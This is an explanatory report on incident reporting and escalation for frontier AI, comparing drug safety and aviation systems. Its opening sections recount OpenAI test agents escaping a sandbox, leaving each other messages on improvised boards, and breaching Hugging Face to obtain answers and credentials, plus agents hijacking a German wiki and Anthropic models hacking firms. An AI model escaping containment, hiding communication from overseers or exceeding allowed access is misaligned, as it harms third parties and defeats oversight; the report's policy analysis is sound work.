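# Reporting, escalation and alert systems for safety concerns about frontier AI models

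## What reports, signals, escalations and alerts are

Reporting, escalation and alert systems carry warnings about a dangerous product or activity from the people who notice a problem to the people who can act on it. Airlines, drug regulators and nuclear operators have run such systems for decades, but they are new for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws.

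### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a developer, meaning a company that builds frontier models. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. It ran them as agents inside a sandbox that should have had no route to the open internet. Agents are programs that take actions on a computer as well as answer questions. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards in the versions its customers use.

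The test was very hard, with 198 of its 898 problems unsolved by any model OpenAI had tried. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They found a way onto the internet, left one another messages, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. No human told them to do any of this. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it.

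The public first learned of the breach from its victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. It described an intrusion that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, its security software raised an alarm on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff compared stolen credentials with Hugging Face and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the breach on 21 July. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, two people told Reuters that OpenAI had realised earlier, on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's post.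 OpenAI replied that the Reuters reporting contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

Governments learned of the incident in different ways. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, which Fox Business identified as the FBI. A White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before the matter became public, as Foo (2026) reported for Reuters. If OpenAI's dates are right, it had about a day to do so.

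Officials in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, said the breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar was still seeking basic information on 2 September, and complained that OpenAI's answer to his questions named no law-enforcement body or government agency that it had told (Casar, 2026). Commission officials had told reporters about their own briefing a month earlier.

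### Telling the terms apart

An *incident* is an event in which an AI model caused or contributed to harm, such as the break-in of 11 to 13 July. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In the same episode, for example, agents planted a tampered piece of software where OpenAI's own test machines might have fetched and run it, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm and exists before anything has happened. OpenAI's automated monitors, which scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not cover these tests, and that gap was already a hazard before the break-in.

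Sources define these categories differently. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, so a proposal to "report all incidents" may cover much more under one author's definition than under another's. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically sorts news stories into incidents and hazards. In its entry *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), the machine-written reasoning is based on actual damage, with a security breach counted as direct harm to property.

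A *signal* is information that suggests a new or changed risk strongly enough to justify an investigation, without proving a cause. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged something scanning the company's internal research network, which could have been an intruder, a badly configured program or a model. Security engineers call such a flag an alert, but in public health and food safety an *alert* is a formal warning to people who can act on it. "Alarm" is a better word for what the software produces. Hugging Face's post of 16 July was also an alert in the formal sense, because the company used it to advise users to replace their access tokens.

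A *report* passes what someone has seen to a person or body whose job is to receive it. A *reporting threshold* is the test an event must meet before anyone has to report it. Thresholds in the American state laws can be high. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) quotes one category that begins at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The reason to have some threshold is to keep the receiving office from getting more reports than it can handle. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the state's law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Lawyers disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach met the thresholds now in force.

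A *reporting deadline* is the time allowed between learning of an event and reporting it. California allows 15 days. It can be hard to establish when a company learned of something. OpenAI says it learned of the break-in on 20 July, but Reuters' sources put the date at 16 July. For the agents' first escape onto the internet, the date could be late May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent at that time using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. Whether the company knew then depends on whether a team's knowledge counts as the company's. A deadline that starts when the company "knows" gives a large organisation some reason to be slow in passing bad news upward.

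*Escalation* means passing a matter up to a body with more authority or wider reach, as Hugging Face did when it went to law enforcement. *Action* is whatever then changes in the world, such as stopping a test or revoking a password.

### The chain, and where it breaks

A working system in any industry follows the same steps. Someone detects a problem and reports it. Someone else assesses the report, escalates it if it looks serious, and sends an alert to the people at risk. Those people act on the alert, and the people who build and run the technology learn from the problem. Any of these steps can fail even when the others work.

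| Step that fails | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|
| Detect | Nothing, until a victim finds the damage |
| Report | Nothing, or a report that arrives long after the event |
| Assess | Nothing, or an authority that holds reports and draws no conclusion from them |
| Escalate | Junior staff or a minor agency knew, and the people in charge did not |
| Alert | Those at risk take no precautions |
| Act | A clear warning, and business as usual |
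| Return the lessons | The same failure again, there or at another company |

An outsider who hears nothing from a developer cannot tell whether nothing happened or the developer failed to detect, report or assess a problem. In OpenAI's case, the public can tell only because OpenAI published its own chronology in August and gave the outside groups METR and Redwood Research limited access to investigate.

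That chronology shows more failure to act on problems than failure to notice them. Detection did fail in part, because the reasoning monitors were not running. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though the estimate is probably generous because OpenAI had by then tuned the monitors to catch the kinds of behaviour its investigation had found. But even without those monitors, OpenAI writes, responders to the alarm of 27 June traced the scanning to the hacking test and worked out that agents were using an internal software store to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

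A week later the agents' activity crashed the software store, and on 5 July another alarm led responders to an intruder with administrator rights. This time they took the store offline, revoked credentials and closed the holes they knew about. On 6 July they also told the maker of the store's software about the flaw, which was a useful but narrow alert. The leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant, although one team had seen such activity in May and the responders of 27 June had described it. They therefore fixed the security problem without addressing the agents' behaviour. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out and built another message board.

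The most important failures came after detection, when an assessment understated what staff had found and the issue was not escalated. More monitoring would not have prevented either failure. OpenAI seems to agree, since its promised changes include clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alarms, responders should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

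In a second OpenAI case, the company's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it to pass messages. OpenAI has filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires such reports "without undue delay", but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met that requirement because the Commission's spokesperson would not say when the report arrived.

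It matters who receives the lessons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body, separates the three activities in its title. The separation is sensible, but it means that a report to a government may not help a rival developer about to run the same sort of test. On 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

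### Why AI models make this harder

One company holds much of the evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack and reconstructed the timeline within hours, but it still could not identify the model. OpenAI had the agents' instructions, their written reasoning and the record of earlier trouble. Soon after the first disclosures, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still needed to know: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, and whether anything similar had happened before. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that something similar had happened before.

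However, Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Even when a developer has the best evidence of why a model misbehaved, the victim may be the first to have evidence that it did. A system that accepted reports only from developers would have received word of this break-in late.

The most dangerous use of AI models may happen inside the companies that develop them, so regulators can't rely on watching what is on the market, as they can with most products. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models, often running versions that are more capable than anything the public can get and have fewer safeguards. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. This is one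 company's measurement on one kind of task, but if it is even roughly right, a model's good behaviour in customers' hands is weak evidence of how it behaves in the laboratory, and a duty to report that starts only at release is too late.

One model also serves many countries, so any flaw in it is present in all of them. Within about six weeks of the breach, the White House and the European Commission had received briefings and, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena. No common procedure connected these responses. In remarks that PYMNTS relayed from Reuters, OpenAI said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour and that the company was working with dozens of government agencies around the world. Separate conversations with these agencies are better than none,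 but each agency knows only what it has heard in its own.

### Seven ways in which reporting systems differ

Wei and Heim identify seven design choices that help in comparing one system with another. They drew these from a review of research on AI governance and on incident reporting in nine American industries where failures can kill: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

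| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous |
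| Follow-up | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action |

The least familiar item is a "situation", which Wei and Heim use to mean a hazard that has come into contact with the outside world but has not yet produced an event. For example, a flaw in an empty sandbox is a hazard, and it becomes a situation once a capable agent is running inside.

How an incident is classified can depend on who reports it. The events of July were a security incident for Hugging Face, unusual only because the intruder was an AI model. OpenAI could also report them as a safety incident, because the model was its own and had done something nobody asked it to do. If the two reports went to different offices, each office might have only part of the account and never share it with the other.

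Wei and Heim favour taking reports from a wide range of people when knowledge is scattered. They cite a study of an emergency room in which staff identified most of the new incidents, while patients, families and the hospital's risk managers identified others. American pesticide reporting has the widest range of sources, drawing on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and most state governments. AI has volunteer-run public databases of incidents, but Wei and Heim judge that these lack support from industry and government and often lack the detail needed to learn from a case.

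The policy goal of a reporting system constrains nearly everything else about it. A system for learning needs candid reports, and people are candid when a report won't get them fired or their company fined. A system for accountability exists to impose those penalties. Wei and Heim found that systems pursuing both goals are rare in practice, and they suggest building separate ones. OpenAI's technical report and Alabama's subpoena concern the same facts and show how the goals conflict, since a company that writes down more for other engineers also gives more information to an attorney general.

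Only the last of the seven dimensions concerns what happens after a report arrives, and Wei and Heim explicitly exclude incidents that grow into emergencies. Comparing how systems handle escalation and alerts also requires asking who may escalate a matter, who may issue an alert, and whether anyone who receives the alert has to respond.

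## Drug safety: how many weak reports become a recognised risk

Drug safety systems look for harms that nobody can recognise from a single case. Regulators approve a medicine after trials on perhaps a few thousand people. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of including no cases. Once millions of people take the medicine, cases appear, but one at a time, in different hospitals and countries, and among patients who were already ill. Pharmacovigilance is the work of collecting and assessing those cases.

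Drug safety reporting in the United States grew out of disasters. In 1937, more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine sold without safety testing. Congress required evidence of safety the next year, and in 1962 it made companies report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recount this history in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025) and call for a similar system for AI models. Whether one could work depends on how the drug system turns reports about sick patients into decisions.

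### One patient, one report

Suppose a man in Lyon starts a new arthritis drug and three weeks later is in hospital with a failing liver. The cause could be the drug, a virus, alcohol or one of his other medicines. His doctor can report the case without determining which, because the system collects reports of suspected side effects. The patient can also report it himself. *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the main EU law on medicines, requires governments to encourage doctors and patients to report such cases.

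A valid report needs only a reporter, a patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected medicine, according to slides from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A good report has much more detail. The eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, the US federal rule, lists fields for the dose, the dates of treatment, the lot number, laboratory results and the patient's other medicines. Two fields bear directly on cause. They record whether the reaction faded when the patient stopped the drug or took less of it, and whether it came back when the patient took the drug again. If both happened, that is about the best evidence of cause a single case can provide.

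Once the company that sells the drug hears of the case, it has a deadline.

| Reaction | EU deadline | US deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, and not on the US label | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious, and already on the US label | 15 days | Next periodic report |
| Not serious | 90 days, for cases in the EU | Next periodic report |

In the US, periodic reports are due every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. A case is "serious" if it involves death, danger to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if it might have led to one of these without treatment. The man in Lyon is in hospital, so his case is serious and the EU's 15-day rule applies.

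The American 15-day rule applies only if the reaction is also unexpected, meaning absent from the drug's current label. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the death of liver tissue still counts as unexpected because it is more severe. The rule also covers foreign cases, so the company may have to tell the FDA about a patient in France. The FDA calls reports filed under this rule "Alert reports", although they go to the agency rather than to people who take the drug.

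After the Hugging Face breach, it was unclear whether OpenAI counted as knowing about its agents' escape once one internal team knew. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* settles the same question for drug companies. The reporting deadline runs from when anyone working for the company, including sales representatives and contractors, has the four minimum items, so the company gains no time by not passing a report to management.

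Under the eCFR rule, a company can also report a harm without admitting that the drug caused it, and may still deny that it did. But if the company fails to keep records or report, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval.

In Europe the report goes into EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions. According to Commission rules reproduced by the legal database Lexaris, EudraVigilance should forward a company's report at once to the country where the reaction occurred. It also has a standard medical dictionary built in, according to EUPATI's patient guide, *EudraVigilance*. The dictionary matters because a computer can't add up cases that one doctor records as "liver failure" and another as "hepatic necrosis" unless someone has coded them consistently.

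EMA passes European reports on to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs. VigiBase holds tens of millions of reports from more than 150 countries. A reaction reported two or three times in each of a dozen countries may look like coincidence in any one country and stand out only in the combined data.

### Counting reports against other reports

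Nobody can read millions of reports closely, so analysts first screen them by computer. They look for disproportionality, which means that a problem such as liver failure makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of other drugs' reports. Suppose the database holds 100,000 reports, divided like this.

| | Liver failure | Any other event | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arthritis drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
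| All other drugs | c = 300 | d = 98,700 | 99,000 |
| Total | 330 | 99,670 | 100,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (30 / 1,000) ÷ (300 / 99,000) = 3% ÷ 0.303% = 9.9

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds in place of shares:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (30 / 970) ÷ (300 / 98,700) ≈ 10.2

The two are close because liver failure is a small part of both rows. Analysts also want to know how far chance could have moved the figure. The usual 95% interval for the odds ratio is

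exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

which here runs from about 7.0 to 14.9. A common screening rule flags a drug and an event if the lower end of that interval is above 1 and there are at least a few reports, often three or five. This pair passes easily.

The *information component* (IC), which the Uppsala centre uses, starts from the number of reports that the analyst would expect if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. The drug has 1% of all reports, so it should have 1% of the 330 reports of liver failure, or 3.3. Then

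IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5 / 3.8) ≈ 3.0

Each unit stands for a doubling, so 3.0 means roughly eight times as many reports as expected. The added halves reduce the effect of small numbers. With one report where the analyst expected 0.01, the raw ratio is 100, but the IC is only about 1.6 and the lower end of its 95% range is far below zero, the usual cut-off. For the arthritis drug, the lower end is about 2.4.

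The table leaves out people who took the drug and were fine, so none of these figures measures the risk of taking it. The arthritis drug's PRR would be 9.9 whether its 30 reports came from among 10,000 users (3 per 1,000) or 3 million (1 per 100,000).

A high ratio does not prove cause either. People with arthritis take a lot of painkillers, and one of the most common, paracetamol, damages the liver in overdose. Reports about an arthritis drug could contain an excess of liver failure because its users also take paracetamol.

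The ratio can also hide a real problem, because it depends on all the other reports in the table. If patients discover that the arthritis drug causes nausea and send in 9,000 reports about it, the 30 liver cases become 0.3% of the drug's reports and the PRR drops to 0.99, even though the drug's risk to the liver hasn't changed. If instead another medicine turns out to be highly toxic to the liver and adds 2,000 liver cases to the second row, the arthritis drug's PRR falls to 1.3.

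### Missing, stimulated and duplicate reports

Most reactions are never reported. Hazell and Shakir's 2006 systematic review covered 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, 30 reports would represent about 500 patients. Newer estimates for the American vaccine database, VAERS, show less under-reporting, but they vary too widely for a single correction factor to convert reports into case numbers. Miller and colleagues estimated in 2020 that, depending on the vaccine, VAERS captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, and between 12% and 64% of cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder.

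Uneven reporting distorts the ratios less than one might expect. If doctors report reactions to new drugs twice as readily as reactions to old ones, a and b are multiplied equally, so the effect cancels out of the odds ratio. If they report liver failure ten times as readily as a rash, a and c are multiplied equally, and that cancels too. A reporting habit specific to one drug and one event does not cancel.

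News coverage creates that sort of habit. In 2007 the maker of New Zealand's standard thyroxine tablets changed their inactive ingredients but not the active one. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the tablets in 30 years. It received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months, as Faasse, Cundy and Petrie described in the *BMJ* in 2009. In the worked example, just 30 extra reports of liver failure, prompted by a television item, would raise the PRR from 9.9 to 19. The reports might all be honest, and some might describe real reactions that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. But the rise would reflect the television coverage as well as any effect of the drug.

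Duplicate reports also inflate the count, but are harder to notice. The doctor in Lyon reports a case to the French authority, the patient reports it to the company, and a year later the hospital publishes it in a journal. If ten of the 30 reports were duplicates, the true PRR would be 6.7. The EU directive requires companies, governments and EMA to cooperate in finding duplicates, and the American rule requires each case to keep the same number in every follow-up.

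Analysts can also partly make up for the missing denominator. Companies in the EU must send EMA periodic safety reports that include sales figures, any prescription data they have, and an estimate of how many people have taken the drug. An analyst can divide the number of adverse reaction reports by these figures to get a rough reporting rate. An unusually high ratio is therefore a reason to check better data, which usually exist in drug safety.

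### From a signal to a decision

Staff at EMA or a national authority first validate the signal by reading the 30 reports. They check whether the timing fits a reaction to the drug, whether there was another obvious cause, whether the label already covers the reaction and whether trials or published research also suggest a link. Many statistical flags do not pass this stage.

A signal that passes earlier screening goes to EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), which includes experts from the national authorities, independent scientists and representatives of doctors and patients. PRAC prioritises signals and assesses them on a timetable that depends on how widespread and serious the problem is. The most common outcome of a confirmed risk is a new warning in the drug's leaflet. PRAC can also recommend a new study, restrictions on use or suspension of the drug's licence,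 but national authorities or the European Commission decide whether to act on its recommendations.

The directive has a separate procedure for urgent cases. A government or the Commission must start it when considering whether to suspend a licence or ban supply, so it begins well before anyone has proved that the drug is unsafe. It also begins when a company tells a regulator that it has withdrawn a drug for safety reasons. An AI equivalent would open an official inquiry whenever a developer halted a model because of its behaviour.

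EMA then checks whether other medicines of the same type share the problem, and widens the inquiry if they do. There was no similar check for AI models in July 2026. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins more than a week after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face breach. A class-wide check would have meant asking every developer about such break-ins at once.

EMA announces the procedure publicly, and companies, doctors and members of the public may send in evidence. PRAC has 60 days to make its recommendation, or fewer if it agrees the case is pressing. A second body then has 30 days to take a position. If the drugs have only national licences, that body is a group of national authorities. Its members carry out the decision if they agree unanimously, and otherwise the majority's view goes to the Commission. If any of the drugs has an EU-wide licence, the second body is EMA's main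 committee for human medicines, which gives an opinion before the Commission decides. Either body may depart from PRAC's advice but must attach a detailed scientific explanation.

A government can suspend a medicine on its own territory immediately, rather than leave a dangerous drug on sale for ninety days. It must tell the Commission, EMA and the other governments why by the next working day. The Commission can also ask for temporary measures at any stage. Governments sometimes act before EMA does, as several did in 2021 when they paused AstraZeneca's covid vaccine.

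Under the directive, a company that plans a public statement about a drug's safety must inform the authorities no later than it informs the public. The authorities must normally give one another 24 hours' notice of their own announcements.

On 3 December 2026, the EU published a new regulation and directive on medicines that will change these rules, but most of the provisions will apply only from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). EMA plans to reduce its scientific committees for human medicines to two and keep PRAC as one of them, according to Labmate Online's *EMA welcomes agreement to revise pharmaceutical law in European Union*.

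### Applying the method to AI models

The first difficulty is defining the product. Every tablet of the arthritis drug has nearly the same composition, and its lot number can be traced to the factory. A chatbot's name may cover several models over a year, and each model's behaviour depends on its instructions, its tools and how much computation it can use on a question. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that rules that regulate the trained model miss much of this, because capability increasingly comes from how people deploy a model. OpenAI's test after the breach supports this, since its models could behave far better with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software.

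If a database treats every model version as a separate product, most versions will have too few reports to analyse. But pooling the versions makes a fault in one of them harder to detect. A fault that triples the rate of some harm in one of ten equally popular versions raises the pooled rate by only 20%.

Biological medicines pose a milder form of this problem, because they come from living cells and can vary from batch to batch. The EU directive therefore calls for reports about them to identify the batch as well as the name. The same approach would suit AI. Every report would include the model's version and configuration, and analysts would decide how to group the reports. Users can't see most of that information, so the developer would have to attach a code to each conversation that identifies the exact setup.

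A regulator also could not simply copy the drug rules' four minimum items. Hugging Face's disclosure had a reporter, a victim and an event, but no named model, and under the drug rules a report without a suspected product is not valid. An AI scheme would have to accept such reports and make somebody responsible for identifying the model.

Usage figures, the denominator in any rate of harm, can be harder to get for AI models than for drugs. A drug's sales appear in company accounts, and in many countries prescriptions also appear in health records that the manufacturer doesn't control. For a commercial AI model, the developer or the cloud company that runs it may be the only party that knows how many people used it, for what and how often. For a model that anyone can download, perhaps nobody knows. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of usage figures first among the unsolved problems of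 their own proposal, because a regulator can't estimate how likely a harm is from reports alone. A law could require the figures, as EU drug law does. A regulator could then check whether a jump in complaints after a launch merely reflected more use.

The comparison group is harder to fix by law. Disproportionality works for drugs because the second row of the table contains thousands of products. AI has a handful of large developers, and one popular chatbot might account for half the reports in a database. A fault shared by every leading model would also be missed. If all chatbots encouraged delusions in vulnerable users to the same degree, the ratio for each would be about 1, however much harm they did together.

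Existing collections of AI incidents can't support this kind of analysis because they mostly record newsworthy events, one entry at a time. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji, Recht and Chen, 2025) gives the example of an entry about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. The paper proposes that ordinary people report their own experiences of a particular system and that someone add up the reports.

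### Comparing reports with users

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a method that works despite the shortage of comparable products. It compares each group's share of the people who report with its share of the system's users. If teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users and 17.5% of those who report harm, they are over-represented among reporters by a factor of 1.75.

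That alone doesn't show that teenagers suffer more harm, because they may simply complain more. The method therefore needs an assumption about reporting. For each group, take the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. If that figure for teenagers is at most b times the figure for all users, then

relative risk ≥ over-representation ÷ b

With b = 1.25 the result is 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so teenagers suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user. The formula requires an estimate of how much under-reporting differs between groups, but not of how much there is in total. The difference is still a guess, but it is much easier to get roughly right than the total.

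An analyst who checks the figures every day as reports come in will eventually see a fluke. One of the paper's tests deals with this by giving each group an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets that the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor. Reports from the group increase the stake and other reports shrink it. If the group is not over-represented by that much, the stake is unlikely ever to grow large, however often the analyst checks. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on the chance of any false alarm, the test flags a group when its stake reaches 290 units.

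Dai and colleagues tried this on reports to VAERS of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after covid vaccination. They fed in the reports in order of arrival and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. On 25 June, the FDA added a warning about myocarditis to its information on the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

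A three-month head start would have been valuable, but the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis. They point out that, at the time, early case studies would have had to identify it as a possible problem. They also had government data on who had received the vaccine, although they had to estimate the figures for each combination of age and sex. The equivalent for a chatbot is the developer's breakdown of its users, if the developer has one. The method also addresses a narrower question than PRAC does. It can find the group that a system harms most, but it will find nothing if the system harms everyone equally.

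### What Gailmard and colleagues propose

Gailmard and colleagues drew on 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 such systems. They propose requiring the main AI developers to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour that emerges in a model, and security breaches. Users and companies that build on the models could report lesser harms voluntarily. The FDA also combines mandatory and voluntary reporting for medical devices, requiring reports from manufacturers, importers and hospitals and accepting voluntary ones from doctors and patients.

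They want the list of incidents that must be reported to be short at first, so that serious reports don't get lost among trivial ones, and would expand it as the agency gained experience. Where possible, reports would go through existing channels, so a failure of AI in a medical device would be reported to the FDA rather than to a new office without medical expertise. The Hugging Face breach would clearly have to be reported under their proposal.

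Drug safety statistics, however, depend on large numbers of unremarkable reports. Without the 99,000 reports about other drugs, the 30 cases of liver failure would mean very little. A database of severe AI events would be useful to investigators but far too small for ratios, so under this plan any statistical early warning would have to come from the voluntary layer. Gailmard and colleagues note that voluntary systems suffer from under-reporting, so the voluntary layer deserves as much design effort as the compulsory one. It needs a report button inside the product, a common vocabulary for harms and an automatic record of the version in use.

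Their case for opening the data to outsiders is stronger. In the RADAR project, which began in 1998, academic researchers investigated drug reactions alongside regulators and found some problems faster than the FDA did alone. The FDA also publishes its main database of drug reactions, so anyone can look for signals the agency missed. Reports about AI would need more editing before release, because a chatbot conversation can identify a person in ways that a dose and a lot number can't.

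Counting reports does not help with a single event, such as one break-in by a group of agents, because one case produces no ratio and waiting for 30 would be absurd. But AI developers can test a suspected cause more easily than doctors, who can rarely give a patient a suspected drug again to see whether the liver fails a second time. If a developer has kept the model version, the instructions and the logs, it can restore the same model, give it the same task in a sealed environment and repeat the run a thousand times.

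## Aviation: how single events and near misses are reported

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington on instruments. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning TWA's, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

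Counting reports, as drug regulators do, could not have revealed the problem at Dulles, because there was only one near miss before the crash. Europe and the United States have since built different systems for getting a single report to someone who can use it. Europe's relies mainly on legal duties, while the best-known American one is voluntary.

### Who must report in Europe, and how fast

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires individuals as well as companies to report. The duty covers captains, air traffic controllers, airport safety staff, the ground crews who fuel and load aircraft, and the engineers who design, build or maintain them. Cabin crew are not normally required to report, but they can use the voluntary channels that every company and government must also run.

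Aviation reports cover "occurrences", events that endanger an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrects them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the types, very few of which depend on anyone getting hurt. Some entries require little judgement, such as any rejected take-off, any use of the crew's oxygen, or flying with the wrong altimeter setting. Others require more, such as contaminated cabin air, which counts only if it endangered someone or could have.

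| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The individual reports, usually to the employer | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event |
| The company reports to its authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of the event |
| The company sends any preliminary analysis and planned fixes, if it has found a safety risk | 30 days after the individual's report |
| The company sends its final analysis, where required | In principle, three months after the individual's report |
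| The authority sends the report to the European Central Repository | 30 days after entering it in its own database |

The authority is usually the national one. Companies that hold approvals from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, report to EASA. Because an employer may learn of an event only from its employee, the two 72-hour periods can run one after the other, and the authority may hear nothing for six days. Governments may not shorten the period to, say, 36 hours, according to EASA's *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*

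According to EASA, a company's reporting period starts when someone there recognises that the rules cover the event. If a computer collected the data, the period starts when the analyst responsible finds the event. The rule for drug companies is stricter, because their reporting period starts when any employee learns the basic facts. The aviation rule is fairer to staff who could not have known better, but it gives extra time to a company that is slow to read its own data.

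The company must then fix the problem, check that the fix works and keep its staff informed. If the authority thinks the fix is inadequate, it must make sure the company does more. These duties were a response to earlier failures. A 2003 directive required EU governments to collect reports but did not specify how anyone should use them to improve safety, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021). Some governments also withheld data from the shared database because they feared others would use it to compare countries' safety records.

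Every aviation safety regulator and accident investigation authority in the EU now has full access to the central repository. Manufacturers, airlines and researchers can request extracts. If an authority finds a problem that another country may need to act on, it must forward the information as soon as possible, without waiting for the routine transfer.

### A near miss outside Paris

On 23 May 2022, an Airbus A320 with more than 170 people on board was approaching Paris Charles de Gaulle when a controller gave the pilots the wrong air pressure, 1011 hectopascals instead of 1001. The pilots set their altimeters to that figure, so the instruments showed the aircraft about 280 feet higher than it was. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the aircraft came within six feet of the ground, about a mile short of the runway. The pilots climbed away because they could not see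 the runway, unaware of how low they had been. No alarm had sounded in the cockpit. One did sound for the controllers, but it did not prompt the climb.

Nobody was injured, but the wrong altimeter setting and the near collision with the ground are both on the EU list. The airline was Maltese, so under the rules its report goes to Malta, while the controllers' report goes to France. Without a shared database, each government might see only one of the two reports. Independent investigators also examine events this serious under Annex 13 to the international aviation convention.

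Authorities rate each event using a method in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). The rating depends on the worst accident that was likely to follow and how close the event came to it, not on the actual outcome. For Paris, the likely accident was a collision with the ground that could have killed more than 100 people, so the event gets an X, the most severe letter.

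A number from 0 to 9 follows the letter and shows how much protection was left. The method lists eight "barriers" against accidents, each with a weight. The assessor identifies the barrier that stopped the event from becoming an accident, then adds its weight to the weights of any later barriers that were still in place. Earlier barriers count for nothing, because the event had already got past them. One reasonable scoring of the Paris approach would be:

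| Barrier | Weight | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | Already passed |
| Planning | 2 | Already passed |
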